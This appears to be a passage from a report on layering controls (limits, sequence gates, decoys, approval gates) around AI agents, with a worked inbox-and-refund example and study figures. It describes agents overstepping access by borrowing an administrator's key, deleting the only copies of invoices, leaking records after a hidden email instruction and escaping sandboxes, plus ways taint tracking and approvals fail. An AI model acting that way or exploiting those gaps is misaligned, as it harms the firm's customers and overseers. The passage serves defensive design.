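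Such overlap may arise partly because both rely on the same uninformative text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a program that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command. With existing systems that judged the text, 63% to 94% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. A human approver who saw only the command would have had no better way to tell the twins apart.

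The paper's own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Without that information, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they see different evidence from the first.

Layers can also fail together when one depends on another. In one of Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations with a weaker policy, the harness requested human approval for most actions only when taint tracking showed that the agent had read untrusted content. This reduced the number of requests, but when taint tracking failed completely, severe harm rose to 7.7% of runs. It stayed at 1.7% with a lower approval threshold that did not depend on taint.

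### The inbox failures against each control

The table covers the three failures in the inbox example and a clerk's attempt to refund a friend. Simple limits appear first because the other controls have to improve on them.

| Failure | Simple limits | Sequence gate | Decoy | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction leaks customer records | Prevent it if the agent can look up and write to only the sender. Staff handle unusual requests. | Prevents it if the rule covers every way out. Some honest replies are late. | Detects bulk copying, sometimes before the email goes. Misses the theft of one record. Staff maintain the fake entries. | Prevents it if the person sees what the attachment contains. Takes about half a minute per email. |
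| The agent borrows an administrator's key | Prevent it if the refund tool accepts no credentials and staff remove old keys. Someone maintains the tool. | Prevents it if labels follow the key from the mailbox. Labelling adds complexity. | Detects use of a fake key, which also fails to work. Misses use of a real one. Honest agents may cause alarms. | Prevents it if the request shows whose key the agent is using. Refunds wait. |
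| The agent deletes the only copies of invoices | Prevent it if the agent has no permission to delete. Staff do the deleting. | Prevents it if a rule requires a second copy. Someone has to think of the rule. | Misses it, because the agent is in the right folder. | Prevents it if the person knows which copies matter. They have to read the list. |
| A clerk has the agent refund a friend | Cap the loss. Staff issue larger refunds. | Usually misses it, because an honest refund leaves the same trace. | Misses it. | Prevents it if someone independent checks the claim. Takes a second employee's time. |

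Strict limits alone could prevent the first three failures, if the firm accepted that staff would do more of the work. The friend's refund is different because issuing refunds is the agent's job. It is a harmful use of a permitted tool, like those that remained under the strict policy in the simulations.

### When each control is worth adding

An extra control is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, beyond what the limits already prevent, outweighs the staff time, delays and upkeep. Suppose the agent issues 400 refunds a month, and four of them, for £100 each, go to customers who invented a double charge. A reviewer who spends 33 seconds on each refund would need 3.7 hours to check all 400, and would save £200 by catching half of the false claims. Tighter limits make the other controls less valuable. If the firm lowered the refund cap to £20, the same work would save only £40.

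If staff can easily undo an action, such as moving invoices to a recycle bin, they can check it afterwards instead of approving it first. This doesn't work for emails or many payments. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a system that let the agent undo its own changes left harm in 21.2% of tasks, about the same as with no approval (19.7%), partly because nobody can recall a credential once it has leaked. Caper has the same limit, since it can only reverse changes inside its isolated copy.

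A decoy alone is also poorly suited to irreversible actions. Its alarm helps if the agent is still collecting records, or if stopping the run prevents further damage. A decoy makes most sense beside a clear boundary that legitimate work never crosses, like the sandbox in the replay where honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of escapes. There it needs little upkeep and can reveal that a limit has failed.

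The firm should rank by severity the actions that the limits still allow, and have its reviewers focus on the worst. A tool's name is a poor guide to severity, because the same email tool can send a reply about opening hours, which needs no approval, and one that gives new bank details, which might. Taint can help identify the risky reply, unless the inbox has so many messages from strangers that nearly every session is marked as tainted.

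**Predictability.** A sequence gate suits work with fixed steps, such as looking up a payment before refunding it. An honest agent will rarely break the rule, and the refusal message can identify the step it missed. A gate is less suitable for a coding agent whose tasks change daily, because legitimate work will produce many unfamiliar sequences. Even on benchmark tasks, broad rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs in one replay. If the payment system can enforce the same condition without the trace, that simpler check is usually preferable.

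Human approval adds most when the reviewer knows something that is missing from both the rules and the trace, such as which folder holds the only copies. The reviewer also needs to see what the action would do, have time to consider it and be independent of the request. If no such person is on duty at night, the agent should wait. An automated reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. It is a better choice than a person for a stream of routine commands, but not for high-stakes changes to live systems.

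The firm may eventually want to stop asking about actions that people always approve. Taneja and Weber calculate how many approvals in a row this would take. If the firm can tolerate a failure rate of *ε* and wants 95% confidence, it needs at least

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ε*)

approvals without a failure, rounded up. For a 5% failure rate, that is 59. Ten clean approvals would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 26%. Taneja and Weber would never remove approval for the most serious types of action, however good the record.

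The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that each approved action was harmless. But an approval shows only that a person allowed the action. If the clerk has been approving refunds without reading them, 59 approvals are very weak evidence that the agent can be trusted to issue the next one alone.
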